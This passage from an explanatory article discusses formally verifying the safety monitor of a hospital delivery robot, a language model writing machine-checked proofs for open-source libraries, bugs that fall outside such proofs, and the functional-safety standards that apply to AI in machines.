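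The method also covers only limits that safety sensors can measure. Corsi and colleagues exclude rules such as not placing a glass cup near the edge of a table. In Europe, a notified body might need to assess the small network, because the network is itself a learned safety component.

### Proofs of ordinary code are getting cheaper

The proof about the doorway concerns a formula, and a programmer could still type a plus sign instead of a minus when coding it, so a second proof has to show that the monitor's code matches the formula. Proofs of this kind used to take a great deal of work. The best-known one, for the seL4 operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

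Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a software verification company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*.

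Claude first turned the existing tests into mathematical specifications. According to the news outlet RBC-Ukraine, it then proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the new version. Ordinary tests had missed one bug, in an image decoder, that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

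A language model is suitable for writing proofs because a separate checker verifies them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A model that writes a robot's permissions has no such safeguard, since no program can check whether a rule is the one the hospital meant.

Making proofs easier to produce helps with the monitor much more than with the learned policy. The monitor is a short program with a precise specification, and if a proof fails because of a bug, an engineer can correct the line. A proof that the policy keeps the robot out of patients' rooms would still need a precise definition of a patient's room. And if the policy enters a ward once in 10,000 passes, no one can prove that it never does, and there is no faulty line to correct. AI may well help researchers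 build verifiers for larger networks, but they would still have to specify precisely what to verify.

The method is limited even for the monitor, because the proofs so far cover only programs that do one thing at a time, in a simplified model of Linux. A maker would have to either keep the monitor that simple or extend the method to software that handles several sensors at once.

A proof also cannot rule out bugs in software it doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a compression program verified with the proof language Lean. In a passage quoted by jmason (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program itself. The tests did find two bugs outside the proofs, one of them in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. Anthropic and Theorem reduce this risk by proving properties of the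 compiled machine code, so the compiler can't introduce an error after the proof. A robot's operating system and the software that reads its laser scanner could still be outside the proof.

### What the standards require

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers three ways of combining it with AI:

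- AI inside a safety function, like the small network that Corsi and colleagues verify;
- conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, like the hospital robot's monitor;
- AI that helps to design or develop safety functions, as Claude would if it wrote the proofs for the monitor's code.

The document describes suitable methods and risk factors but imposes no requirements because, as the testing and certification company Nemko points out, it is a technical report. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series. BSI lists the same three uses in the series' scope, along with security threats that could affect safety. Consultation on a draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

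Car makers have a stricter document, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in 2024. It includes requirements that a maker must meet to claim conformity. It applies to AI in road vehicles, so it doesn't cover a delivery robot in a corridor.

None of these documents requires the maker of the hospital robot to prove anything about its policy. If the maker relies on a monitor to keep the robot out of the wards, the ordinary standards for safety functions are more relevant. A proof can show that the monitor's code is correct, but the scanner, the controller and the brakes wear out, and an engineer has to add up their failure rates to show that the whole function reaches level d.
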